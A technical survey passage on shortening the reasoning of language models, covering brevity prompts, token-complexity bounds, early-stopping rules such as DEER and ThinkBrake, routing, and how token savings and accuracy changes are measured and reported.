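Prompting GPT-4o to reason without proper grammar cuts its token use by two thirds and lowers its accuracy by two points, but the same prompt lowers Llama's accuracy by six points. No prompt is best for every model. When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length, almost all the prompts fell close to a single curve, so the length of the reasoning mattered far more than its form. More prompts fell below the curve when weaker models worked on harder problems.

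These models date from 2024 and have no special training for long reasoning. Brevity prompts can lower accuracy much more in models with such training. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026), for example, Chain of Draft lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 81.7% to 45.3%.

### A minimum length for each question

Lee and colleagues explain the single curve by hypothesizing that, for a given model, each question i has a token complexity τᵢ. Whatever the prompt, the model should answer correctly if its response has at least τᵢ tokens and incorrectly if it has fewer. On one MATH-500 question, the threshold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 53 tokens, and all but two of the 31 prompts fitted the rule.

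The researchers estimated τᵢ as the threshold that correctly sorted the most of a question's 31 responses into right and wrong, or as infinity if no response was right. The fitted thresholds sorted between 90% and 97% of responses correctly, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures somewhat overstate the support for the hypothesis, because the researchers tested each threshold on the same responses they fitted it to, and a question that every prompt gets right fits the hypothesis automatically. The best fits were on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark.

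If the hypothesis holds, it gives a lower bound on the mean number of tokens. For example, three questions might have minimum lengths of 20, 50 and 200 tokens, while a model's full traces for them are 150, 250 and 500 tokens long.

| Question | Minimum | Full trace | Every trace cut to 40% | Every trace cut to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 150 | 60 | 45 |
| B | 50 | 250 | 100 | 75 |
| C | 200 | 500 | 200 | 150 (wrong) |
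| Mean | 90 | 300 | 120 | 90 |

Answering all three takes at least 20 + 50 + 200 = 270 tokens, so the mean can't fall below 90, which is 3.3 times shorter than the full traces. Cutting every trace by the same proportion can't get that far. At 30% the mean is 90 tokens, as in the ideal case, but A and B still have tokens to spare while C doesn't have enough. In general, the smallest mean that preserves the highest possible accuracy is

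T* = (1/n) Σ τᵢ

where n is the number of questions and the sum covers only those the model can solve. The ideal policy spends nothing on the rest. With a smaller budget, it solves the cheapest questions first. A mean of 30 tokens, or 90 in total, pays for A and B and leaves C unanswered.

The prompts left responses much longer than this bound. Lee and colleagues report that "Be concise" made responses 1.2 to 1.4 times shorter, while the bound allowed reductions of 3.2 to 11.2 times. (Their table gives slightly wider ranges, 1.16 to 1.47 and 2.61 to 11.16.) In the most extreme case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 200 tokens per GSM8K question by default and 136 when asked to be concise, against a bound of 18.

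However, "Be concise" shortens responses less than some other prompts do. On the MMLU-Pro questions, the ungrammatical prompt made GPT-4o's responses 3.1 times shorter, compared with a bound of 4.8. Much of the gap between "Be concise" and the bound there comes from the choice of prompt, although the ungrammatical responses were slightly less accurate.

Reaching the bound would require knowing each question's minimum in advance and writing exactly that many tokens. TALE-EP attempts this by first asking the model to estimate the number. On the MMLU-Pro questions, it used more tokens than the ungrammatical prompt and was slightly less accurate. Its response lengths had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the estimated minimums, compared with 0.54 for the ungrammatical prompt, which doesn't mention difficulty. The models already wrote more on harder questions, and asking them for an estimate did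 not improve the correlation.

### Stopping rules

An early-stopping rule doesn't have to predict the minimum. It looks for signs that the model has passed it:

1. The model reasons until it reaches a permitted stopping point, such as the end of a sentence.
2. The program reads a signal. This can be a probability that the model has already computed, or the model's confidence in a trial answer.
3. The program compares the signal with a threshold.
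4. If the signal passes, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model answers. Otherwise the program discards any trial answer and the reasoning continues.

The three rules below differ in every one of these parts.

| Rule | Stopping point | Signal | Stops when the signal is | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | The word "Wait" | Confidence in a trial answer | Above about 0.95 | 30% to 43% of words |
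| ThinkBrake | End of a sentence | Margin between continuing and stopping | At most 0.1 for most models | 8% to 30% of thinking tokens |
| Entropy rule | End of a first block of up to 8,192 tokens | Mean entropy of the block | At or below the mean for correct answers | 27% to 51% |

**DEER.** Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, use "Wait" because reasoning models often write it when they begin to check a result or change approach. The program replaces the word with a request for the final answer. The confidence in the resulting trial answer is

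C = (1/n) Σ max p(aₜ)

where n is the number of tokens in the trial answer and max p(aₜ) is the highest probability the model gives to any token at position t. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80, then C is 0.92. At a threshold of 0.95 the program puts "Wait" back and the model carries on. (The published pseudocode omits this step. Taken literally, it would request the same trial answer forever.)

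Yang and colleagues tested DEER on four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. For the 14-billion-parameter model, average output fell from 3,850 words to 2,180 and average accuracy rose from 67.6% to 69.3%. With DEER, this model solved three more of the 30 problems on AIME24 but two fewer of the 40 on AMC 2023. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model performed about equally well at thresholds from 0.94 to 0.97. At 0.9, its accuracy dropped sharply, while its output was only slightly shorter.

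The choice of stopping point also affects the trade-off between length and accuracy. When Yang and colleagues used "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", the 14-billion-parameter model had about 10 chances to stop per trace instead of 34. It shortened its reasoning by 31% instead of 43%, and its accuracy was 3.3 points higher. The conference version (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports average reductions of 19.1% to 80.1% across 11 models and 10 benchmarks.

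**ThinkBrake.** A trial answer costs extra tokens. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, avoid this by reading a probability the model computes anyway. At the end of each sentence, the program finds the likeliest next token other than the end-of-thinking marker and calculates

m = log p(likeliest other token) − log p(marker)

It stops the reasoning if m is at most τ (here a threshold, unrelated to token complexity). At τ = 0.1, the marker must be at least 90% as probable as the most probable alternative. If that alternative has a probability of 0.40 and the marker has 0.30, m is 0.29 and the reasoning continues. If the marker instead has 0.37, m is 0.08 and the reasoning stops.

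The logarithm matters when the model is unsure how to continue. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.05 and the marker has a probability of 0.01. The plain difference is small, at 0.04, but the token is five times as likely as the marker, so m is 1.6. A version of ThinkBrake that used plain differences scored 30% to 35% on the AIME problems, while the logarithmic version scored 62% to 67%.

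Song and colleagues used a separate set of problems to choose τ, settling on 0.1 for the Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1-7B and 2.5 for Phi-4-Reasoning. At 2.5, the marker can end the reasoning even when it is only one-twelfth as likely as the competing token. The table shows averages over six mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, ThinkBrake | Thinking tokens saved |
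|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | 30.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | 13.5% |

The two models that saved the most tokens also lost accuracy, mainly on hard problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 77.1% to 67.2% on AIME24 and from 76.2% to 62.8% on AIME25. DEER scored slightly lower on the same model, at 63.3% and 60.0%.

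**Entropy.** Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, let the model reason for up to 8,192 tokens and then make one decision. At each token they take the 20 likeliest candidates, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H is 1 bit for two equally likely candidates and 0.47 bits for a 0.9 to 0.1 split. The method averages H over the whole block and compares the result with the mean for correct answers, estimated from as few as five to ten examples. If the block's average is higher, the model gets up to three more blocks to refine its answer.

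On AIME24, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.47 bits when its first answer was right and 0.71 when it was wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, which lacks the reinforcement learning that reasoning models receive, showed almost no difference (0.24 and 0.26), so the rule doesn't work for that model.

The savings reported for this rule appear to be the share of questions stopped early, not the share of tokens saved. Every figure for the 30-problem AIME sets in the paper's main table is a whole number of thirtieths, such as 36.7% or 43.3%. If these are shares of questions, the token saving would be smaller, because stopping after one block of four saves at most three quarters of the full budget. A second table gives 24% for Qwen3-30B on AIME24, where the main table gives 43.3%. The paper also describes checking the stopped questions against the answers from the full four-block process, which would not show whether the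 answers after the first block were right.

A single average over thousands of tokens is at least not easily changed by brief fluctuations. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that rules that check entropy at every step can be triggered by a brief dip while the model is still uncertain. Its proposed method averages over intermediate answers and looks for a lasting change.

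### Stopping too soon

A stopping rule can end the reasoning on an answer that is stable but wrong. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) examines this problem in rules that stop once several trial answers in a row agree. In one MATH-500 problem, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the same wrong answer, 37, at ten consecutive checks. A rule requiring three matching answers stopped it at token 256. Without the rule, the model reached the correct answer, 46.

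Across 1,500 traces, the first answer that three consecutive checks agreed on was right 50.5% of the time, while the full traces ended with the right answer 90.7% of the time. Requiring 12 matching answers still saved 32% of tokens, but 10.6% of the stops ended on an answer that the model would later have abandoned. Of those 216 stops, 155 gave a wrong answer where the full trace would have given the right one, 16 kept a right answer that the model would have changed to a wrong one, and 45 were wrong either way.

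Most of these wrong answers came before the model had settled on a value. Mo and colleagues labelled 134 wrong stops from an exploratory run by hand and judged this to be the case in 57% of them, where the request for an answer had produced a placeholder. The model had settled on the wrong value in only a quarter, and the rest were formatting errors. Two differently worded requests at the same point produced different answers 54% of the time early in a trace and 16% of the time near the end.

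Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the agreement rule, and none saved enough tokens while staying within their limits on lost accuracy. DEER met both requirements. At a 28% token saving, with trial answers counted, it lost 0.5 points of accuracy, compared with 6.0 for the best agreement rule. A model may repeat the same guess at every check while still giving it a low probability, which DEER can detect.

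The Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, according to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026). For these models, DEER also requires the model to write the end-of-thinking marker unprompted after the trial answer. On MATH-500, using the marker alone was more accurate than using confidence alone, which supports ThinkBrake's choice of signal.

The losses on AIME suggest that ThinkBrake also stops some traces too soon. Song and colleagues instead attribute them to reasoning that went wrong after the problem was solved, because ThinkBrake stopped later on average than an ideal rule that uses the right answer to pick the best stopping sentence. But full reasoning continues even longer and scored about ten points higher on AIME24, so stopping late can't explain the loss. Even if ThinkBrake stops late on average, it may have ended some traces before the model could correct an error.

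PUMA, a method from Min and colleagues, also checks the reasoning itself. A small model compares each step with the previous one and flags steps that only repeat it. The program requests trial answers only at flagged steps. It ends the reasoning if two trial answers in a row agree, the first has a confidence above 0.98, and the second's confidence isn't much lower. Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA cut token use by 26.2% and preserved accuracy.

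### Stopping too late

If the threshold is too strict, the model keeps reasoning after the answer is settled. At a threshold of 1.0, DEER produced longer outputs on MATH-500 and lost accuracy because the model had more time for harmful overthinking. On graduate-level science questions, where confidence often stays low, 27% of the 14-billion-parameter model's traces never triggered a stop.

Checks that don't lead to a stop still use tokens. In *SABER* (2026), a method that also tests trial answers, these checks made up 2.8% to 4.9% of the generated text. DEER's checks can use far more. When Min and colleagues counted every token, DEER used 22% fewer tokens than full reasoning on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking but 31% more on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B.

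Inserting the marker doesn't always end the reasoning, either. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that some models keep reasoning in the answer and later write a second marker. With DEER, this happened in 33.9% of QwQ-32B's responses on average but in only 1.3% of Qwen3-14B's. It never happened when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ended its own reasoning on MATH-500. It happened more often when DEER had removed more of the trace, up to about 40% of the time for the largest cuts.

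Koh and colleagues suspected that the model was giving the inserted marker too little weight when it wrote the answer, so they increased that weight in the 14-billion-parameter model. Among the 99 MATH-500 responses that had resumed reasoning, only 19% still did so, and the answers shrank from 1,678 tokens to 777. Their accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, which suggests that in many of these cases the model still needed the reasoning that DEER had tried to cut. Accuracy on the other 401 questions rose by 3.2 points, so the overall score hardly changed.

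The best threshold depends on the task as well as the model. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) set their thresholds using sample questions from the intended workload, to limit the share of questions the model answers correctly with full reasoning but incorrectly when stopped early. When they applied a stopping rule to a different task without resetting its threshold, this share exceeded the limit in 18 of 44 cases.

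One study compared a learned stopping rule with a fixed token budget for every question. With a 5% limit, the learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more tokens than the fixed budget on free-form mathematics with Qwen3 models, but on MMLU-Pro it saved fewer on average. A fixed budget can therefore compete with a learned rule, provided the model is allowed to answer when the budget runs out.

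Learned stopping rules can also use the model's internal activations. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a small classifier trained on DeepSeek-R1's activations predicts which multiple-choice option the model will pick. Stopping the reasoning when the classifier is 95% confident cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original performance. The method leaves DeepSeek-R1's weights unchanged, but the classifier needs training and access to the activations.

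### Answering directly or reasoning first

A user can skip the reasoning phase by inserting an empty thinking block before the model starts to write, a technique that *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) calls NoThink. Song and colleagues tested ending the reasoning immediately on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Accuracy barely changed on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (94.3% to 94.2%), and fell slightly on GSM8K (95.1% to 92.6%), but it fell from 95.3% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 77.1% to 3.3% on AIME24.

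Routing is meant to shorten reasoning on easy questions without lowering accuracy on hard ones. A router sends each question either to a direct answer or to full reasoning. It can be a small classifier, a prompt, or a rule based on the type of question. Questions go to full reasoning when their estimated difficulty is above a set threshold.

Lee and colleagues calculated how many tokens a model could save with a perfect check on its answers. The model first answers directly, then reasons step by step only if that answer is wrong. GPT-4o answers 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly in about 10 tokens. If the other 58% took the usual 586 tokens, the mean would be about 350, a saving of 40% with no loss of accuracy. The real saving would be somewhat smaller, since harder questions get longer responses. This was the only strategy they tried that clearly beat the common curve, but it requires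 a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A router that uses only the question must choose before the model generates any reasoning, so it has much less information than a stopping rule, which can use hundreds of tokens of reasoning. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) therefore treats the router's choice as a harder form of early exit.

AdaptThink uses reinforcement learning to teach a reasoning model to decide for itself whether to begin with an ordinary trace or end the thinking phase immediately. The training favours direct answers as long as accuracy does not fall. AdaptThink needs no second model at inference time, but it is strictly a training method, and changing the balance between reasoning and direct answers requires training again. A separate router works with any model, including a commercial one, and its operator can quickly change the difficulty threshold.

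### Effort settings in commercial models

Commercial providers let customers make a similar choice with a labelled setting, such as OpenAI's reasoning effort. The label doesn't specify a number of tokens.

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested several providers' models at different settings in September 2026. Its questions concern Petri nets, which are diagrams of how a system can move from one state to another. A typical question asks whether the system can ever get stuck. The table shows accuracy on the hardest level, where random guessing scores about 25%.

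| Model | Medium | High | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3% | 59.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.1% | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.5% | 41.3% | not tested |

Turning reasoning off lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 54.3% at "medium" to 25.7% at "none" on a sample from all difficulty levels, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step work in both cases. At "none", the model sometimes wrote visible steps as long as its usual hidden reasoning, but it often stated results without deriving them. This limits the idea that length alone determines accuracy, which Lee and colleagues had already restricted to reasonably informative reasoning.

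Koussios and colleagues had a language model classify 2,960 failures. Invalid conclusions, counting errors and failures to explore enough possibilities became less common at higher effort settings, but misreadings of the diagram stayed about as frequent.

Researchers have found that similar reasoning-effort labels often correspond to very different numbers of reasoning tokens in different model families. A comparison at equal labels can therefore favour whichever model uses more tokens at that label. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.6 Sol comes last of the four models at "medium" and first of the three tested at "xhigh".

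## How a token reduction is counted and reported

A token count is more precise than an effort label such as "medium", but a reported reduction still depends on which tokens the researchers counted, for which answers, and against what baseline. The accompanying change in accuracy can also be reported in several ways.

### One result, several headlines

The table shows TokenSkip's result for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 at a target ratio of 0.7.

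| Quantity | Before | After | Possible headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.6% | 46.7% | Down 1.9 points, or down 3.9% |
| Wrong answers | 51.4% | 53.3% | Up 3.7% |
| Reasoning tokens | 503 | 349 | Down 30.5%, or a ratio of 0.69 |
| Seconds per question | 16.37 | 11.55 | Down 29%, or 1.4 times as fast |

The 3.9% is the fall in points divided by the baseline, 1.9/48.6. Xia and colleagues use this relative figure when they report a decline of "less than 4%". Elsewhere in the same paper, they report a 79% drop on GSM8K when outputs are cut off at half length, but that figure is in points. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 7.0%, a relative loss of 92%. The two measures differ most when the baseline is low. If a model scores 10% on a hard benchmark, losing 5 points means losing half of its correct answers.

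Tang and colleagues use "compression ratio" for the share of tokens kept, while *TL;DR* (2025) uses "compression rate" for the share removed. A value of 0.3 therefore means a 70% saving in the first paper and a 30% saving in the second.

Mistakes in reporting ratios can mislead readers. *Efficient Inference for Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), lists TokenSkip's GSM8K accuracies in reverse order, with 86.7% at a ratio of 0.5 and 78.2% at 1.0, and gives 113 tokens for both. TokenSkip actually scored 78.2% at 113 tokens, but someone relying on the 0.5 row would conclude that it halves the trace without losing accuracy.

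A reported ratio may also be the target rather than the realised ratio. *BFS-PO* (Parascandolo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reprints Tang and colleagues' results for TokenSkip on AMC2023. At a target of 0.6, traces averaged 2,077 tokens, compared with 2,092 for the unmodified model, so the realised ratio was 0.99. Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 20.0%. The realised ratio also depends on the baseline, and is 0.89 when measured against the 2,333 tokens TokenSkip wrote at a target of 1.0. The ratio in the training data can differ greatly from both realised ratios.

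### Which tokens and which answers

Tang and colleagues count only the tokens in the thinking section. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (Zhen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) also leaves out the answer's closing statement, so that differences in answer format don't affect the count. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the model generates, which is closer to what a customer pays for and also works for commercial models with hidden reasoning traces. Lyu and colleagues also include the final answer in their inference ratio.

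If a method shortens a reasoning trace from 1,000 tokens to 600 and the written answer stays at 300, it cuts the reasoning by 40% but the total output by only 31%. Counting only the thinking section also overstates the saving when a model resumes reasoning in its answer after an early stop, because those tokens are left out of the count.

Min and colleagues also count the trial answers that models generate under some early-stopping rules. On GPQA Diamond, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B generated about four times as many tokens with DEER, one such rule, as it did with full reasoning. Counting only the final response would have left out most of those tokens.

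Researchers must also decide whether wrong answers count toward the average length. *From Long to Short* (Han, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) averages over correct answers only. This can make a model look more efficient when it has only become less accurate. For example, if a model solves three questions in 150, 250 and 500 tokens, its average is 300. If it then fails the third question, the average over correct answers drops to 200, even though it used as many tokens as before on the other two.

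Han and colleagues noticed a related problem when they tested EDIT, their method for finding short answers by sampling under different step limits. On MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B, their table lists 110 tokens and 30.2% accuracy for ordinary prompting, and 108 tokens and 52.4% for EDIT. (The text of the paper gives 121 tokens and 61.7% for EDIT.) The lengths are nearly the same, but ordinary prompting fails far more often. They recalculated the averages, counting every wrong answer as the length of the longest wrong answer times a penalty factor greater than 1. Ordinary prompting then averages 2,283 tokens and EDIT 824, so EDIT's token reduction grows from 2% to 64%. The recalculated average depends on accuracy and the chosen penalty as well as on length.

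### Three ways to average

Zhen and colleagues report that their method shortened the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by 41.3% across three benchmarks. The reductions were 67% on GSM8K, 58% on MATH-500 and 30% on AIME24. Other ways of combining the same results give much larger figures.

| Calculation | Saving |
|---|---|
| Average the three benchmarks' token counts, then compare (as reported) | 41.3% |
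| Average the three percentage savings | 51.5% |
| Add up the tokens for all 1,849 questions, then compare | 60.6% |

AIME24's long traces dominate the first calculation even though it has only 30 problems. GSM8K dominates the last because it has 1,319 questions.

The same choice arises within a benchmark. Tang and colleagues compute a ratio for each question and then average the ratios. Kaiser and colleagues use totals to calculate correct answers per token, because averaging over individual questions would give too much weight to short, lucky successes. If one trace shrinks from 100 tokens to 50 and another from 10,000 to 9,000, the mean ratio is 0.70, but the ratio of the totals is about 0.90, so the bill falls by about 10%, not 30%. Lyu and colleagues describe their target ratio as an average over individual examples, but their printed formula divides one total by another.

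The average saving also depends on how a paper counts increases in length. *TL;DR* sets the saving on a benchmark to zero if the outputs got longer, and then averages over benchmarks. This rule gives an average saving of 7% for DEER's five results on the Nemotron model. Without the rule, the equally weighted average is a 67% increase in tokens. Min and colleagues weight the benchmarks by their number of questions and report an increase of 31%.

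PUMA weights accuracy differently from token savings. It raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 58.0% to 60.2%, but that average gives the 30 problems of AIME24 as much weight as the 500 of MATH-500. Most of the gain came from three more correct answers on AIME24. With the weights used for token savings, the 2.2-point gain in accuracy would become a loss of about 0.8 points.

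### Token caps

A token cap affects both accuracy and length. In the main TokenSkip experiments, the cap was 512 tokens for GSM8K and 1,024 for MATH-500. Many MATH-500 answers reached the cap, so Xia and colleagues multiplied that cap by γ. At γ = 0.7, it was about 717 tokens. Accuracy was below the original model's at every setting.

They then repeated the test with the original cap of 1,024. At γ between 0.7 and 0.9, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 1.3 to 2.6 points above the original model's. Under the other cap, the same fine-tuned model was 1.9 points below the original at γ = 0.7.

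Xia and colleagues scaled the cap to make the comparison of compression ratios fair. But a scaled cap also cuts off long answers to hard questions, even if TokenSkip has shortened them by the requested amount. A tight shared cap instead favors the shortened model, because the original model loses some answers when it runs out of tokens, and a shortened trace is more likely to fit. The gain under the original cap may therefore reflect more finished answers rather than better reasoning. A much looser cap for both models would help separate these effects.

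A cap on output length can also make a reduction look smaller than it is. Suppose a model's uncapped traces for two questions are 400 and 3,000 tokens long, and a method halves both. The true reduction is 50%. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the average falls only from 712 tokens to 612, a reduction of 14%, because the second trace reaches the cap both with and without the method.

Baselines in different papers are hard to compare for this reason. On AIME24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 8,681 tokens before training in Zhen and colleagues' tests, 12,019 in ExpThink's and 16,531 in GR³'s. Its accuracy was similar in all three, between 27.9% and 30.0%. Zhen and colleagues limited responses to about 16,000 tokens, so their average could not have reached 16,531. They also left the final answer statement out of the count, but that is usually short. A 30% saving is about 2,600 tokens from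 the lowest of these baselines and about 5,000 from the highest.

Kaiser and colleagues recommend reporting cut-off answers separately from wrong ones. They tested models on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles, with a limit of 32,768 tokens for the question and output together. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75%, but it was usually right when it finished, and most of its lost efficiency relative to OpenAI's o3 came from running out of tokens. A higher limit might therefore help it considerably, but would do little for the many other models that finished and gave a wrong answer.

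### Fewer tokens and less time

TokenSkip's time savings were close to its token savings because Xia and colleagues ran one question at a time on one graphics card. Commercial servers usually process many questions together in a batch. If the server waits for the whole batch to finish, the longest answer determines the time. For example, if a batch has three answers of 1,000 tokens and one of 8,000, halving the three short answers saves 14% of the tokens but no time.

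Continuous batching reduces this waste by giving a finished answer's place to the next question. *When Is Thinking Enough?* used it for its own early-stopping method and reports 25% to 40% lower latency on MATH-500 and AMC. In the same comparison, DEER shortened the final outputs but took longer than full reasoning. According to the paper, this was because DEER's program waited for every answer in the batch to reach a stopping point before checking any of them, and because it checked too often. The waiting is a fault of the implementation, so the result doesn't show that DEER's stopping rule must be slow.

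*SpecExit* (2025) also found that previous early-stopping methods saved relatively little time and were slower than full reasoning on some datasets. Its own method reduced time more nearly in proportion to tokens. On GSM8K, it cut DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's output by up to 66%, which would make generation about 2.9 times as fast if the proportion were exact, and the measured speed-up was up to 2.5 times.

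The reported length of an answer can leave out some of the computing used to produce it. EDIT generates 64 answers to each question and reports only the length of the one it selects. Its 108-token answers on MATH-500 therefore take far more computing to produce than one ordinary answer.

Training also takes GPU time, which the developer recovers only after enough use. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with TokenSkip takes two hours on two GPUs, or four GPU-hours. At γ = 0.7, the similar-sized Llama model saved 4.8 seconds per MATH-500 question on one GPU of the same type. It would take about 3,000 questions to recover the fine-tuning time, and more to recover the time spent generating and scoring the training traces. Reinforcement learning takes much more GPU time. Zhen and colleagues used 64 data-centre GPUs and had the model write eight responses to every training question.

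Kaiser and colleagues therefore treat generated tokens as one measure of cost, and they track GPU-hours, spending and elapsed time separately.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

A model can also reason without writing tokens. Normally, each new step takes as input the vector (a list of numbers) for the token the model has just picked. Continuous-vector methods skip picking a single token and pass on a vector that needn't correspond to any word.

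Three examples are:

- Coconut feeds the model's internal state at one step directly into the next. Developers train the model to reason this way before it writes its answer.
- CODI trains a model so that its internal state after a few continuous steps resembles the state a teacher reaches by writing out the reasoning.
- Soft Thinking needs no training. It blends the vectors of the possible next tokens according to their probabilities. If "add" has a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the first vector plus 0.4 times the second.

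Each continuous reasoning step takes a full pass through the model's layers but produces no text. A model that takes 20 such steps and then writes a 5-token answer makes 25 passes, though its text contains only 5 tokens. Counting passes is therefore a fairer way to compare it with a model that writes out its reasoning.

Liu, Wu and colleagues' survey lists Coconut at 8.2 tokens per GSM8K question and TokenSkip at 113. But Coconut was run on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than the Llama-3.1-8B used for TokenSkip, and its accuracy was 34.1%, so the two results are weak evidence of which method is better. Parascandolo and colleagues note that continuous methods have so far been less accurate than written reasoning. They also cite recent findings that the basic form of Soft Thinking often does worse than ordinary token sampling and mostly behaves as if it always picked the most likely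 token.

### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, so a model's score on it would differ somewhat on another sample of the same size. If a model answers each of n questions once and gets a share p right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a measured accuracy is 2.2 percentage points for 500 questions at an accuracy near 49%, 0.95 points for GSM8K's 1,319 questions at an accuracy near 86%, and 9 points for AIME24's 30 problems at an accuracy near 50%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so for a score of 50% on AIME24 it runs from about 32% to 68%.

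The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The table applies this formula to several results.

| Result | Accuracy change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| TokenSkip, Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K, γ = 0.5 | −8.0 | 1.5 |
| TokenSkip, Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500, γ = 0.5 | −8.4 | 3.1 |
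| TokenSkip, Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500, γ = 0.7 | −1.9 | 3.2 |
| TokenSkip, Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K, γ = 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Extra-CoT after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | +0.6 | 3.0 |

The two losses at γ = 0.5 are too large to be chance. The other three changes are smaller than their standard errors, so each could reflect a small loss or a small gain. The same is true of TokenSkip's gains of 1.3 to 2.6 points with the original cap. PUMA's three extra correct answers on AIME24 amount to 10 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 13.

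These standard errors are probably too large, because both models answered the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both scores, and that part of the error cancels out. A paired test such as McNemar's uses only the questions on which the two models differ. Let b be the number that only the original model gets right, and c the number that only the shortened model gets right. The change in accuracy is (c − b)/n, and when b and c are small compared with n, its standard error is approximately

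√(b + c) / n

TokenSkip's loss of 1.9 points on MATH-500 amounts to nine or ten questions. The reported 46.7% can't be exact, since accuracy on 500 questions with one answer each must be a multiple of 0.2%. If only the original model answered 30 of the questions correctly and only the TokenSkip model answered another 20 correctly, the loss is 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.4, which could easily be chance. If those counts are 15 and 5, the loss is the same but the standard error is 0.9, which is fairly good evidence of a real decline. Readers can't work out these counts from the overall accuracies, so researchers need to publish results for each question.

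Repeated sampling reduces the error that arises because models usually pick tokens partly at random, so they may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. Zhen and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME24 problems and 4 to each question on the larger benchmarks. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each AIME24 problem, 64 samples would reduce the standard error from 9 points to about 1. If it always solved half the problems and never solved the others, repetition would not reduce the error. Real models fall between these extremes. More samples give a better estimate for those 30 problems, but testing whether the result holds generally requires more problems.

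Parascandolo and colleagues tested their trained models with 16 random seeds. On AMC2023, BFS-PO averaged 64.7% with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and DAPO, the reinforcement-learning method it builds on, averaged 60.7% with a standard deviation of 3.4. The 4-point difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points from random decoding, so decoding alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the benchmark has only 40 problems, and the seeds varied only the testing, not the training, which could also have changed the scores if repeated.

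## Scores that combine accuracy and length

When one method saves more tokens and another keeps more accuracy, ranking them requires deciding how much accuracy a given token saving is worth. A combined score builds that decision into a formula.

A single score for accuracy and length can be used to rank methods or choose a setting automatically. *Correct, Concise and Complete* compares a model trained only by reinforcement learning (68.8% accuracy with 6,303 tokens) with one that was first fine-tuned on short answers (69.0% with 6,344). The paper argues that a combined score is the better way to rank models like these, since neither clearly wins on both measures. But the main scores trade accuracy against length in different ways, and a method sometimes improves a model by one score but not by another.

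In the formulas below, A₀ and T₀ are the unmodified model's accuracy and mean token count, and A and T are the same quantities after shortening.

### Accuracy per unit of computation

Ma, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Valve*, divide accuracy by an estimate of the computing used:

ACU = A / (parameters × T)

ACU includes the parameter count because a larger model does more computation for each token. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-405B scored 95.6% with 187 tokens and QwQ-32B-Preview scored 95.1% with 741. QwQ's ACU is three times as high (0.40 against 0.13, in the paper's units), even though it generates about four times as many tokens, because it is a much smaller model.

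When two versions of the same model are compared, the parameter count cancels and the score reduces to accuracy per token. A model can raise this ratio by giving much shorter answers, even if they are less accurate. In the prompt comparison by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o got most questions wrong when it gave only the final answer, yet its accuracy per token was 30 times as high as when it reasoned step by step.

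Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *EffiReason-Bench*, object that ACU undervalues small accuracy gains near the top of the scale. Raising accuracy from 96% to 98% halves the number of errors but increases ACU by only 2%.

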